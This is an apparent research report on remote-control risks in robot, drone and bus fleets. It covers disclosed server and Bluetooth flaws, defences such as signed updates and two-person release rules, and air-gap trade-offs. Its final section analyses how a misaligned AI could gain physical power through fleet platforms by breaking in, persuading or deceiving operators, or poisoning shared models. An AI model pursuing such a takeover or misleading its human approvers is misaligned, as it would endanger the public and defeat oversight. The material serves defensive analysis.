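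DJI's statements about misuse became more reassuring over time. It first said that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Later, DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reported no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. It also listed three security certifications for the Romo, but DJI does not give their dates. If the Romo had them when it went on sale, they did not ensure that the server checked who owned each robot.

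Azdoufal had found other flaws, including a way to view a Romo's video without its security PIN. DJI later fixed that flaw and agreed to pay him $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to The Verge's *DJI will pay $30K to the man who accidentally hacked 7,000 Romo*.

Pudu Robotics, a Chinese maker of restaurant, cleaning and delivery robots, had much the same weakness in its dispatch system. BobDaHacker (2025), in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, reported that Pudu's management service checked whether a user had a valid login, but not whether the robot belonged to that user. Anyone with a login could view a robot's past jobs, change its settings or send it on a new job. Opening a trial account may have been enough to get a login, according to The Register's *Chinese Pudu robots found open to hijacking*.

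The Register puts Pudu's fleet at over 100,000 robots in more than 1,000 cities. If most of them used this service, an outsider could have sent far more machines on jobs than in any other case here. But BobDaHacker did not count the robots online or describe one moving. The post's scenarios, such as robots taking documents out of an office, are guesses about what an attacker might do.

The researcher BobDaHacker reported the flaw on 12 August 2025, and Pudu had fixed it by 29 August. In the original post, BobDaHacker accused the company of ignoring the warnings until its customers complained. After a meeting with Pudu, the researcher withdrew the accusation and wrote that the first emails had never reached the right people.

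### One server at Tesla, one in every hospital at Aethon

Tesla's fleet server, Mothership, carried remote commands and diagnostic data for all its customers' cars. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how Hughes combined several small flaws to get into Tesla's network. He then found a flaw in Mothership that let him pose as any car whose identification number he had, and he got those numbers from a Tesla database.

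Hughes reported the flaw to Aaron Sigel, Tesla's head of software security. On the phone, Hughes asked Sigel for the vehicle identification number of the nearest Tesla, then moved the car with Summon, a feature that moves an empty car in and out of tight spaces. Tesla staff worked overnight and fixed the main fault within hours. The company paid Hughes $50,000, several times its usual maximum, which supports his account of how serious the flaw was.

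Summon could move a car only a few dozen feet forwards or backwards. Hughes had access to the whole fleet, but the cars could do little by remote command in 2017. A similar flaw in a robotaxi platform would be much more dangerous, because such platforms are designed to dispatch cars across a city. A few months after the break-in, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, joked publicly that someone who hacked all autonomous Teslas could send them to Rhode Island.

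In February 2026, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate committee that nobody had ever taken control of the company's vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* disputes this, citing the Hughes case and a 2016 test in which researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab operated a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away. Electrek adds that it knows of no malicious takeover.

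Moravy also said that a Tesla's driving controls are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". The following month, Tesla told Senator Markey that remote operators can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles per hour once the onboard system grants access. The two statements are consistent only if Moravy meant that outside commands go through the car's software instead of straight to its controls.

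Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines, meals and supplies around hospitals, and each hospital normally has its own server. Cynerio found the flaws while working for a hospital whose server had no internet connection, so an attacker would have had to get onto the hospital's network. Cynerio then found several other hospitals whose servers were open to the internet, and reported that it could control the robots at each one from its laboratory.

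The five flaws could let an intruder create an administrator account or send commands without an account. The commands could set a robot's speed, call a lift or open medicine drawers. The software also included an on-screen joystick. Cynerio writes that it could control the robots and that it "saw where" it could move them, but it doesn't describe any specific trip by a robot.

CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reports that Cynerio found the flaws in December 2021 and worked with Aethon from January. The fixes were ready before Cynerio published its findings in April. Aethon had to patch the robots at each customer's hospital, and some sites needed new firmware and an updated operating system. Tesla had fixed the main vulnerability for its entire fleet overnight by repairing one server.

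Local servers limited how many robots one intrusion could reach, but they slowed the repair. All the hospitals ran software with the same flaws, so an attacker could have repeated the intrusion at every exposed site. Separate servers protect robots better when they have separate passwords and cannot be reached from the internet.

### Unitree's remote-access service and the Bluetooth flaw

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, shipped its Go1 robot dog with a remote-access service that started automatically when the dog had an internet connection, and did not tell owners about it. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that anyone with a certain management key could connect to any online dog. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the researchers reached the web interface and live camera without a login. If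 an owner had not changed the onboard computer's default password, an intruder could take over the dog completely.

The service's records listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some time, but only two were still active, so a command sent that day could have reached only those two. The full list still mattered for privacy because it included robot dogs at several leading American universities.

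In its reply, quoted in Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, Unitree said that hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" of a third-party service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines with high-level permissions. Unitree had closed the service, and said that its newer models were unaffected and that such services were common in the industry.

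Unitree presumably meant this reply as a defence, but it confirms the researchers' main point that anyone with a single key, whether a hacker or a Unitree employee, could alter the programs on customers' robots. An American congressman called the backdoor intentional, but Makris told Axios that he and Finisterre could not determine whether it was deliberate or the result of careless engineering.

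In September 2025, the same two researchers disclosed a different flaw, which attackers could exploit without going through a server. It affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots accept a Bluetooth connection during Wi-Fi setup, and they all used the same built-in encryption keys. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, someone within Bluetooth range could use this connection to run any program on the robot with full privileges.

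Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them. Nobody has reported seeing this happen, although some retellings describe it as a real event. The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarts a robot.

An intruder who breaks into a central server can reach robots in many countries at once, but the maker can end that access by repairing or disconnecting the server. A Bluetooth infection would spread only between robots that came close to one another, so a laboratory with twenty humanoids would be at much greater risk than twenty owners in different towns. But Unitree could not have stopped such an infection by switching off a server. Makris also warned that an attacker could block new firmware on an infected robot, which would prevent the maker from repairing it in the usual way.

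The researchers first contacted Unitree about the flaw in May. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers made it public, the company said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

### Attacks by people who were not testing

Malicious intrusions are harder to document than security tests because attackers do not publish reports. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums, used them to chase pets and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, according to The Verge's article on the Romo. The article does not include the number of robots or whether the hackers used a central server, so the incident is not evidence that they controlled a fleet.

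A reported attack also targeted servers that supply modified drone firmware to Russian forces. Such a server offers deeper control than one that only dispatches drones, but interrupting the supply would have little effect on drones that already had the firmware. To take control of those drones, the attackers would have had to replace the firmware on the servers with their own version and wait for crews to install it. The reported attack does not establish that any drone flew with the attackers' version.

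### What each defence would have stopped

If each Hookii mower had had its own password, and the broker had accepted that password only for that mower's channels, someone who broke into one mower could have reached only that one. Both conditions are necessary. Each Romo owner already had a separate token, but DJI's server did not limit what the token could reach. Even both measures together would not stop someone with the broker's administrator account, which can override the channel limits.

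Defences against a captured server therefore have to be on the machine itself, and the most important is checking that updates are signed. The exoskeleton checked new firmware only with a checksum, a number calculated from the file to detect accidental damage. An attacker who alters the file can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature would let the exoskeleton detect the change, provided the secret key was not on the captured server.

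To guard against a stolen or misused signing key, a company can adopt a two-person release rule, under which two people with separate keys must approve each update. Suppose that ten employees can approve releases and that each has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of their key in a given year. If one approval is enough, the chance that an attacker gets what they need is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%

If the attacker needs two of the ten keys, it falls to

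1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 1.6%

This assumes that the thefts are independent, which is optimistic. One successful attack on the company's password system could expose all ten keys, and a manager might be able to order two employees to approve the same release. An intruder who controls the server can also skip the approval count if the server does the counting and then signs the update with a single key, but needs two keys if each robot checks for two signatures itself.

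Onboard limits restrict what a machine will do even when a command appears genuine. A mower could be built to stay within its garden, or a delivery robot to keep to walking pace near people. These limits protect against a compromised server only if the server cannot change them. In hospitals using Aethon robots, an intruder could have sent a command to switch off the laser that a robot used for navigation.

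An intruder might also influence a robot without sending it any commands. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, points out that a compromised cloud service could change a robot's decisions by altering the information its model receives. A speed limit would still work, but checking who sent each command would not detect the problem.

### HoLA Robots and the honest centre

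Some security research on robot fleets addresses the opposite danger, in which the server is trustworthy but some robots are not. In *HOLA ROBOTS*, Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) consider a warehouse where a central planner sends routes to the robots, which report back their positions. A compromised robot could enter a forbidden area while reporting that it was still on its route.

The first proposed remedy is for robots to report which other robots they see. The planner can calculate which robots each one should see at each moment, so an unexpected or missing sighting exposes a robot that is giving false reports. A clever attacker would then study the announced routes and look for a detour out of sight of every other robot.

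The second remedy is to announce less of the plan. Suppose an attacker wants to send a compromised robot down an aisle at step 3. If the planner has announced that a neighbouring robot will turn south at that step, the attacker knows it won't see the compromised robot. If that move is still secret, the neighbour might turn north and see it. Before each announcement, the planner checks that every forbidden detour carries some risk of discovery. If any detour doesn't, the planner announces fewer steps, down to one if necessary. For 100 robots, the check took no more than two minutes on one processor core.

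Wardega and colleagues prove that this deters any attacker who acts only when certain of escaping detection. The proof does not cover attackers who will risk detection or do not mind being caught. It also assumes that compromised robots cannot coordinate with one another.

The method depends on a trustworthy central planner, because the planner computes the routes, sets how much to reveal, and checks the sightings. The researchers' attacker model includes only compromised robots, so they assume without argument that the planner is trustworthy. An intruder who controlled the planner could send robots into the forbidden area as part of the official plan, and every sighting would match.

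### Why the published cases are mostly cheap robots

Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. The Go1 sells for less than $4,000 in the United States, and Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* lists the Romo at around $2,000. Independent researchers can buy either robot, take it apart and publish the results. They can't buy a Waymo robotaxi or an Amazon warehouse robot, and testing either company's servers without permission could be a crime.

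The published cases also leave out failed attempts, because a researcher who tests a well-protected server and finds nothing has little to publish. Nobody has counted how many systems researchers have examined, and seven flawed systems would be much more alarming out of eight than out of 500.

The Hookii and Pudu results are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could break into a robotaxi platform. Waymo describes much stricter access controls for its remote assistants, and a company whose cars carry passengers has more reason to pay for security than a mower maker does. But the lack of published break-ins at Waymo or Amazon is weak evidence that their platforms are secure, since outsiders have had little opportunity to test them. In 2017, when Tesla was already a large carmaker, one persistent customer got into its fleet server.

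Security can differ greatly between two products from the same company. While OnDefend was testing DJI's drones and finding only minor problems, Azdoufal was viewing a map of thousands of DJI vacuum cleaners that he could access with his token. Nobody has published a comparable test of the servers that dispatch robotaxis or warehouse robots.

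## Tests and field records of local and air-gapped control

In August 2025 Ruter, the company responsible for public transport in Oslo and surrounding Akershus county, examined two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. City buses have drivers, but newer ones receive software from their manufacturer's servers, as robots and drones do. Ruter wanted to learn what a manufacturer could do to a bus through that connection and how to prevent it.

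### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* covers two buses, a new Yutong from China and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. The VDL could not receive over-the-air updates. Yutong had direct access to its bus for updates and diagnostics, and a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter inferred from this access that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

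Some press reports dropped the qualification. An Associated Press story in Newsday began by saying the test showed that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter's published account does not describe anyone doing so.

| Claim | Status after the test |
|---|---|
| Yutong can send software to each bus | Found |
| The connection reaches the battery and power controls | Found |
| Yutong could stop a bus | Inferred, not demonstrated |
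| Yutong could steer a bus | Not claimed |
| The cameras could send pictures out | Ruled out, since they had no internet connection |
| Removing the SIM card would isolate a bus | Not tested |

*Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, in the German transport magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, complains that Ruter should have compared the Yutong with a modern European bus that also had online functions. The complaint is fair, because Ruter's pairing shows how a connected bus differs from an unconnected one but almost nothing about how Chinese and European makers differ. The new Mercedes eIntouro also takes updates over the air, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The magazine also suspects a plan to hold back Chinese competitors, but its evidence for this is much weaker. It is mainly that Ruter's chief executive and Norway's transport minister had called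 for stricter tenders at a trade fair three weeks before the results came out.

Ruter also reported a finding that got less attention: experts discovered vulnerabilities in a Chinese software-update platform whose clients include Yutong. The provider has since dealt with them. Ruter does not describe what an attacker could have done with them. If they allowed an outsider to plant a false update, that person might have had the same access as Yutong, and perhaps access to the vehicles of the platform's other clients.

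### Yutong's reply and the SIM card

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus, the company said the unit handling the data connection has no physical link to steering, propulsion or brakes, and that over-the-air updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. It also said it installs an update only after the customer agrees.

Requiring the customer's consent does not limit what the connection could do if Yutong, or someone who had broken into its servers, ignored that requirement. The claim about wiring does address what the connection could do, but it is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply, because a bus without power stops whether or not anyone can reach its motor. The two could both be right if the connection can read the battery's condition but cannot change its settings. Ruter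 could settle this by sending a bus inside the mountain a genuine update meant to cut its power. It would probably need Yutong's help to produce the update, and according to Nahverkehrspraxis, Yutong had no part in the test.

Yutong and its British importer said customers who were worried could switch off the connected unit or take out the SIM card without affecting normal driving. Ruter found few links between the systems on the bus and only one route from the critical systems to the outside, which it thought would be easy to close.

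Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, are more doubtful. Tjomsland works on Lion Cage, the project behind the test. The two point out that nobody demonstrated removing the SIM card, and that the testers only proposed isolating the communications module that contains it. Data can also enter a modern vehicle by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a SIM built into a chip may be hard to find. Lion Cage planned to test removal in autumn 2026, and Breivik and Tjomsland expected the solution to be less simple than pulling out a card.

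Ruter is also installing a way to delay signals to the bus so that it can examine updates before they arrive. During the delay, staff can ask what an update is for and try it on one bus first. They cannot read the update because, as Breivik and Tjomsland explain, the maker encrypts the process and treats it as its intellectual property. The trial would reveal a faulty update that disabled the bus at once, but would probably miss one written to do harm three months later.

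Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses, or nearly 22 per cent, are Chinese-made, with 76 more on order for Oslo. The 305 include buses from all Chinese makers, so Yutong could reach at most that many of the buses now in Ruter's fleet.

### Reviews in four other countries

Several other governments and operators responded to the Norwegian results, mostly by asking questions rather than by testing buses.

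Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports* says that Movia, the transport authority for the Copenhagen region, had 469 Chinese-made electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong. Movia commissioned the consultancy EY to compare manufacturers. EY published its assessment in September 2026 and found no documented reason to regard Chinese buses as a greater risk, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. Yutong got full marks for its documents on software updates. But EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, a method that can reveal that a maker has no procedure for approving updates but not that it left a connection out of the documents.

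In Britain, a member of the House of Lords said in January 2026 that officials had already confirmed a flaw in the buses. The minister, Lord Hendy, replied that departments were still looking into it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In May, Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander told a parliamentary committee that the roughly 600 Yutong buses in England get their software in a workshop, not remotely (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses*, 2026).

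In *Answer to question on notice*, Steel told the territory's parliament that Canberra's public bus operator also installs new software itself in a controlled environment, and that over-the-air updates had never been enabled on its Yutong fleet. The local distributor had said that the European model in the news was not sold in Australia. In Singapore, manufacturers assured the government that buses already in service could not receive remote commands, and independent technical assessments were under way in January 2026.

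Daily service in England and Canberra is useful evidence that Yutong buses can carry passengers without remote updates. It is weaker evidence that the buses are isolated, because a bus with updates switched off may still have a mobile connection for diagnostics. How much the setting protects a bus also depends on who can switch updates back on.

*Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (Tu.no, 2026) reports that Norway's transport ministry has proposed guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the rule that buses must be emission-free, which would let counties buy diesel buses where security requires it. Breivik and Tjomsland object that modern diesel buses also run on software, so switching fuel would not remove the maker's access.

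### An on-site controller and a private network

The Norwegian company AutoStore builds warehouses in which robots drive on top of a dense grid and lift bins out of the stacks below. Its *5 Components to Success* describes the Controller, an industrial computer that runs the grid in real time. The customer's software sends a high-level request, such as for a certain bin at a certain workstation. The Controller then plans the robots' movements, prevents collisions and manages their charging and safety systems, according to AutoStore's *Controller*. Because the Controller is in the building, moving a bin does not require a decision from a distant server.

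Like Kiva's designers, AutoStore advertises "no single point of failure", which again is true of the robots but not of the Controller that assigns their work. One of the company's software brochures is more realistic, describing automatic backups of the system's state that let staff swap in new Controller hardware or restart after a complete power failure. The brochure also describes a console through which "superusers" can control the whole system in real time. Anyone who captured a superuser's account would gain the same control over the site.

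An AutoStore warehouse has its own controller, but it relies on the customer's warehouse management system to record what each bin contains and to back up that information. If that system runs in a distant cloud, a broken internet connection could leave the site without work, as may have happened at Amazon in October 2025. The warehouse also needs software updates. *AutoStore Software & Firmware Update Instructions*, from the AutoStore supplier Kardex, describes one method, in which a technician connects a computer to a port or robot by cable while the rest of the grid keeps running. If each robot took ten minutes, which is a guess, one technician would need more than 33 hours to update 200 robots.

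Mines and ports often build private wireless networks, because public coverage is poor and a stopped truck is expensive. Vehicles on a private network can still be controlled from far away, because the network restricts who can use the radio link but not where orders come from. At Rio Tinto's iron-ore mines in Western Australia, driverless haul trucks exchange data over wireless networks at each mine, but staff supervise them from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The trucks also rely on satellite navigation and their makers' software, both of which come from outside the mine.

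### DJI without the internet

In June 2025 DJI released FlightHub 2 On-Premises, the version of its dispatch platform that runs on a customer's own servers. DJI (2025) says one engineer can set it up in a day under recommended conditions and that it can run on a closed network. A later product, FlightHub 2 AIO, is a 1.8-kilogram box with the software preinstalled, and an emergency service can carry it in a vehicle.

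Despite the name "On-Premises", customers can also install DJI's software in a public cloud, which would make it an operator cloud in the sense used here. DJI (2025) promotes both products as capable of complete air-gapped operation, but the same article lists simultaneous access to internal and external networks as a feature of the AIO. An AIO connected to both networks is not air-gapped, and an intruder might use it to cross from one to the other.

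DJI remains involved in several ways after the servers move:

- **Licences.** The software needs an activation code, according to DJI's developer site. The AIO uses a plug-in licence key, so it presumably doesn't have to contact DJI each time it starts.
- **Upgrades.** The basic package includes one year of them, after which the customer has to pay for more.
- **Firmware.** The drones' built-in software still comes from DJI, and heliguy, a drone dealer, explains that staff load it from offline packages.
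- **Information about the world.** Users have to find and import their own maps and elevation data. DroneDJ adds that live weather, text-message alerts and some AI services are available only in the cloud version.

Outdated elevation data or an undetected storm could crash a drone, just as a bad command could. When the system is isolated, the customer, rather than DJI, has to keep this information correct.

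The company has been inconsistent about how far the isolated version lags behind the cloud version. In June 2025 it described updates as "less frequent" than in the cloud and warned that some features might arrive later. By October it said customers could "immediately access the newest software", and DJI makes a similar promise to developers. On a closed network, however, customers can install new software only after someone has carried the package in.

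A pilot who works offline with only a controller can load firmware and restricted-zone permits from a memory card. According to DJI's *User Guide*, customers can review the files first. Because DJI encrypts its firmware, this review can confirm a file's source but reveals little of its contents. The permits still come from DJI's website, so the company decides whether a drone that never contacts it may enter a zone, at least where the old zones are still in force.

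### Drones that finish without a link

Military designers have a stronger reason than warehouse operators to avoid relying on a connection, because the enemy will try to jam it. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies to an area chosen before launch, searches for radar signals and dives at their source, with no operator guiding it. In some newer attack drones, a pilot picks a target on a video screen and onboard software tracks it for the last part of the flight, so jamming that starts then does not protect the target.

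Such a drone still depends on outside services before take-off for its software, its target or search area, and often its maps. Many designs also use satellite navigation in flight, which an enemy can jam or falsify separately from the command link. The Russian drone crews who got modified firmware from servers that attackers reportedly hit depended on those servers, even if their drones never contacted them in flight.

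Nobody can call back a drone that keeps operating independently after it loses its link, even if a commander then learns that the target is an ambulance. A warehouse robot under VDA 5050 also follows a rule written in advance, but it is much less independent, since it stops at the end of its released route when it loses contact.

### Stuxnet, and malware that travels by USB stick

Malicious software can reach an air-gapped system, which is cut off from outside networks, if someone carries it in on a portable drive. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, reached Iran's nuclear programme this way.

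The Stuxnet malware targeted a plant at Natanz, Iran, that enriches uranium in fast-spinning tubes called centrifuges. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives and infected a Windows computer as soon as someone opened the drive. It then searched for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. If the controllers ran the targeted arrangement of equipment, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges, and part of its code replayed recordings of normal readings so that the operators would not notice. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

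Suppliers were probably an important way in for Stuxnet. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which Kaspersky, another security company, later identified as firms connected with industrial equipment. These firms' engineers or files could reach places the attackers could not. Journalists reported in 2019 that an agent recruited by Dutch intelligence had also helped get the software into the plant. Parts of Stuxnet carried valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so checking signatures would not have been enough to stop it.

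The security company ESET reported in 2024 that a group it calls GoldenJackal had stolen files from isolated computers at a European government organisation. The group's software infected a computer with an internet connection and copied itself to any USB drive that someone plugged in. When the drive was plugged into an isolated computer, the software collected documents and hid them on the drive. It sent them out over the internet when the drive returned to the first computer. The group was spying and did not move any machine, but the method is relevant to robots because the drive could also carry instructions to the isolated computer.

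Both attacks took far more work than stealing a password to Hookii's server, which gave access to 267 mowers at once. An air gap therefore protects well against casual intruders but much less well against a state willing to spend years on one plant.

### Late fixes and halts that never arrive

Isolation has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. DJI acknowledged some of them in 2017 when it announced the first version of its offline mode, warning that the app would not show no-fly zones or temporary flight restrictions, or notify pilots about new firmware. A pilot who went offline for privacy could therefore miss both a firmware fix and a flight restriction around a forest fire.

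Suppose an air-gapped site installs robot updates once a quarter. A security fix that the maker publishes at a random time will wait 45 days on average and 90 at most. Robots connected to the maker's cloud might have it by the next morning. Aethon took four months to repair its hospital robots, while Tesla fixed its server in one night, which suggests that the example is plausible.

A site that delays updates also delays harmful ones. If the maker discovers its mistake within a week, most sites on a quarterly schedule will never have installed the bad version. A site can keep this advantage while reducing the delay to security fixes if it installs urgent ones within days and waits a month for new features. But someone at the site then has to judge which fixes are urgent, relying mostly on what the maker says.

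Isolation does more harm to a central halt, because a late halt has no value. If a maker learns that a robot's battery can catch fire, it can stop every connected robot within minutes, but it has to telephone an air-gapped site, where the call might go unanswered. A driverless fleet that nobody could reach from outside could not obey California's two-minute order to leave an emergency area. An isolated site therefore needs its own stop control, and staff on every shift with the authority to use it.

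### Local servers with a cloud above them

Many designs divide the work between local computers and a distant cloud instead of choosing one. Engineers call computing on or near the machines "edge" computing, and sometimes use "fog" computing for a layer of local servers between the machines and the cloud. Typically, the local layer handles urgent tasks, such as keeping two robots from colliding, and the cloud handles forecasts, long-term planning and new software.

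Such a site can work without the cloud until it runs out of stored tasks. A warehouse that has 4,000 orders on its local server and completes 500 an hour can run for eight hours after losing its internet connection. The robots will then stop because they have no orders left, even if every local computer still works. A robotaxi service gains less from stored orders because passengers book only a few minutes ahead. But a server in each city could at least tell cars where to park, which might have shortened the Wuhan stoppage if a lost connection caused it.

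Kollmorgen, whose software guides automated vehicles in factories, sells a cloud tool called Cirrus that lets engineers open a site's layout from anywhere and get the latest software. The cloud part of the tool always requires internet access. An internet outage would not necessarily stop vehicles that already have their layout, but it might prevent engineers from using the tool to change the layout.

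A mixed design that works well during an outage may offer no protection if someone takes over the cloud. If the cloud can replace the software on the local server, whoever controls the cloud can eventually control the server and every robot below it. The local layer adds security only if it can block some of what the cloud sends. For example, it could enforce speed limits that the cloud can't change, or hold every update until two people at the site approve it. Ruter's plan to delay signals to its buses is a simple version of the second idea.

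### Capture through the next update

The operator of an isolated site trusts the software's maker each time it installs one of the maker's updates, even if staff carry the file in by hand. 2GIS, which sells map software, documents one set-up for private networks with internet access and another for those without it. In both, new versions come from 2GIS.

The attack on SolarWinds, an American software company, shows how this can go wrong. In 2020 intruders hid a back door in an update to the company's network-management program. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The back door lay dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers' server for commands.

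An air-gapped customer who installed that update would have had the back door, but the attackers could not have sent it any orders. Isolation helps because it forces an attacker to decide everything in advance, as the makers of Stuxnet did. But some harmful commands are simple enough to write in advance, such as a rule in an update that stops every robot on a certain date. That rule would work equally well in a cloud and in a sealed building. Sending robots to places the attacker chooses on the day is much harder without a connection.

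A site can reduce the risk by installing each update on one robot first and setting that robot's clock a few months ahead. This would expose a simple date trigger, but not a trigger that depends on a particular place or load. The site can also require a second signature on each update from someone other than the maker, which helps only if the maker's updates cannot remove that requirement.

### Four arrangements compared

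The ratings below are judgements from the cases described here and in earlier sections, not measurements.

| | Vendor cloud | Operator cloud | On-premises | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one compromise | Potentially every customer's machines | One operator's fleet | Usually one site | One site, or every site through a shared update |
| Work during an internet outage | Depends on the machines' own software | The same | Continues while stored work lasts | Unaffected, if orders are given on site |
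| Speed of repair | Hours to days | Hours to days, after the maker supplies a fix | Days to months | Weeks to months |
| Ease of oversight | One place to inspect, but the maker owns it | One place, owned by the operator | Many places, with records in the operator's hands | Inspectors have to visit each site |
| Cost | Lowest at the start | Servers and specialist staff | Equipment and staff at every site | Highest |
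| Exposure to insiders | Maker's staff and customer's staff | Operator's central staff, and the maker's through updates | Site staff and visiting technicians | Few people, but with physical access |

The first row is easier to judge with numbers. Imagine 10,000 robots divided equally among 100 sites. If they all depend on one cloud server with a 1 per cent chance of capture each year, the expected loss is 100 robots a year, and the chance of losing all 10,000 is 1 per cent. Now give each site its own server, also with a 1 per cent chance of capture, independent of the others. The expected loss is still 100 robots a year. The chance that at least one site falls is much higher, at

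1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

but the chance of losing all of them in the same year is practically zero. Separation makes break-ins more frequent and much smaller.

Local control looks worse if two assumptions change. A warehouse with one part-time engineer may defend its server less well than a large company defends its cloud. If each site's yearly chance of a breach is 3 per cent, the expected loss triples to 300 robots a year. All 100 sites may also install updates from one maker. If an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of getting a harmful update signed and accepted everywhere, the yearly chance of losing all 10,000 robots is also 0.5 per cent, half of what it was with the cloud.

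The costs are harder to estimate because buyers rarely publish them. DJI charges by device and by year, which suggests that a small user must keep paying to stay independent of the cloud. Buyers could also change suppliers. Movia estimated in August 2025 that buying European instead of Chinese electric buses in future tenders would cost it an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year. Denmark may trust the European makers more, but their buses would still have remote access.

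Local control also changes which insiders pose a risk. A dishonest employee at a cloud company might reach thousands of machines, but colleagues can review the commands and an automatic log can record them. A technician who connects directly to robots in a sealed plant can reach far fewer of them, but may be working alone and may also have access to the log if it is stored on site.

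## The argument that fleet platforms would give an AI system physical power

Software on a server cannot lift a box or block a road by itself. A fleet platform can do both through the machines connected to it, so some researchers worry that an AI system in command of one would gain physical power. The argument has four steps:

1. Many machines obey a small number of control points.
2. An AI system could gain a control point by breaking in, by persuading people, or by lawful appointment, when an owner puts it in charge.
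3. The commands available there would serve the system's aims.
4. People could not take control back in time.

### Who makes the argument

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating the whole argument in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published by the American research organisation RAND. They consider a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, exists alongside millions of capable robots. Such robots could be "one software update or hack away" from carrying out an attacker's instructions. The attackers they describe are mostly governments, organised groups and individuals who use AI, but also include a "misaligned" AGI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. They expect robots to do more good than harm in most contexts, and note that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive.

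Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a broader argument about AI systems that plan ahead and seek power nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could affect whether such a system succeeds, including money, secrecy, influence over people, and automated infrastructure such as drones, vehicles and factories. Carlsmith expects automated infrastructure to be easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human workers, and regards general-purpose robots as especially important. But the list is partly meant to show how many obstacles an AI could face, and Carlsmith calls going from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". Carlsmith's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 covers every route, so it is not an estimate of the risk from robots alone.

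Carlsmith also warns that multiplying probabilities in an argument with several steps can mislead. Suppose a reader gives the four steps above probabilities of 80, 50, 40 and 30 per cent, which multiply to 4.8 per cent. Each probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that has secretly taken over a well-defended platform is evidently good at avoiding detection, so the chance that people fail to stop it might be 60 per cent instead of 30, which doubles the result to 9.6 per cent. A reader who forgets this will underestimate the danger. Readers may also overestimate every step if they find the story vivid.

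### Few control points in each fleet, but many fleets

The first step of the argument is fairly well supported for a single fleet. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI work at the security company ESET, told The Edge Singapore that robots in a fleet often share a login service, management platform or update channel, so an attacker may not need access to the robots themselves. Waymo's recalls and DJI's signed firmware confirm this for two large fleets.

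This step in the argument is much weaker as a claim about all the world's robots. Vermeer and colleagues compare the number of robots with the size of the American federal workforce to show how far robots could outnumber the officials responsible for them. But their total combines market data for mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones from many makers, and no known control point reaches them all. An AI trying to control them all would have to break into one company after another, and the first break-in might alert the others.

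Vermeer and colleagues answer that many robots could share the same vulnerability. Shared AI models could make this more likely. Gong and colleagues describe how someone could hide harmful behaviour in a model before robots use it. If several makers built their robots on the same model, whoever altered it could influence machines that don't share a fleet platform.

### Breaking in and persuading

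AI-assisted testers have already gained permission to command a fleet of lawnmowers, but this is weak evidence that an AI could take over a well-defended platform. Carlsmith points out that an AI's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time, which other AI systems may help build. Defenders can also fix a flaw for a whole fleet by repairing the server once, although they have to find the flaw first.

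An AI could instead persuade someone who already holds an account. It might pose as a manager, offer money, or give a tired operator a good reason to approve a release. Requiring two approvals makes this harder unless both people get their information from the same AI. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of language models in drone dispatch, describes systems in which the model summarises the state of the fleet, compares possible assignments and explains them to a human operator. The operator's approval works as a check only if the operator can find out what the drones are doing without relying on the model.

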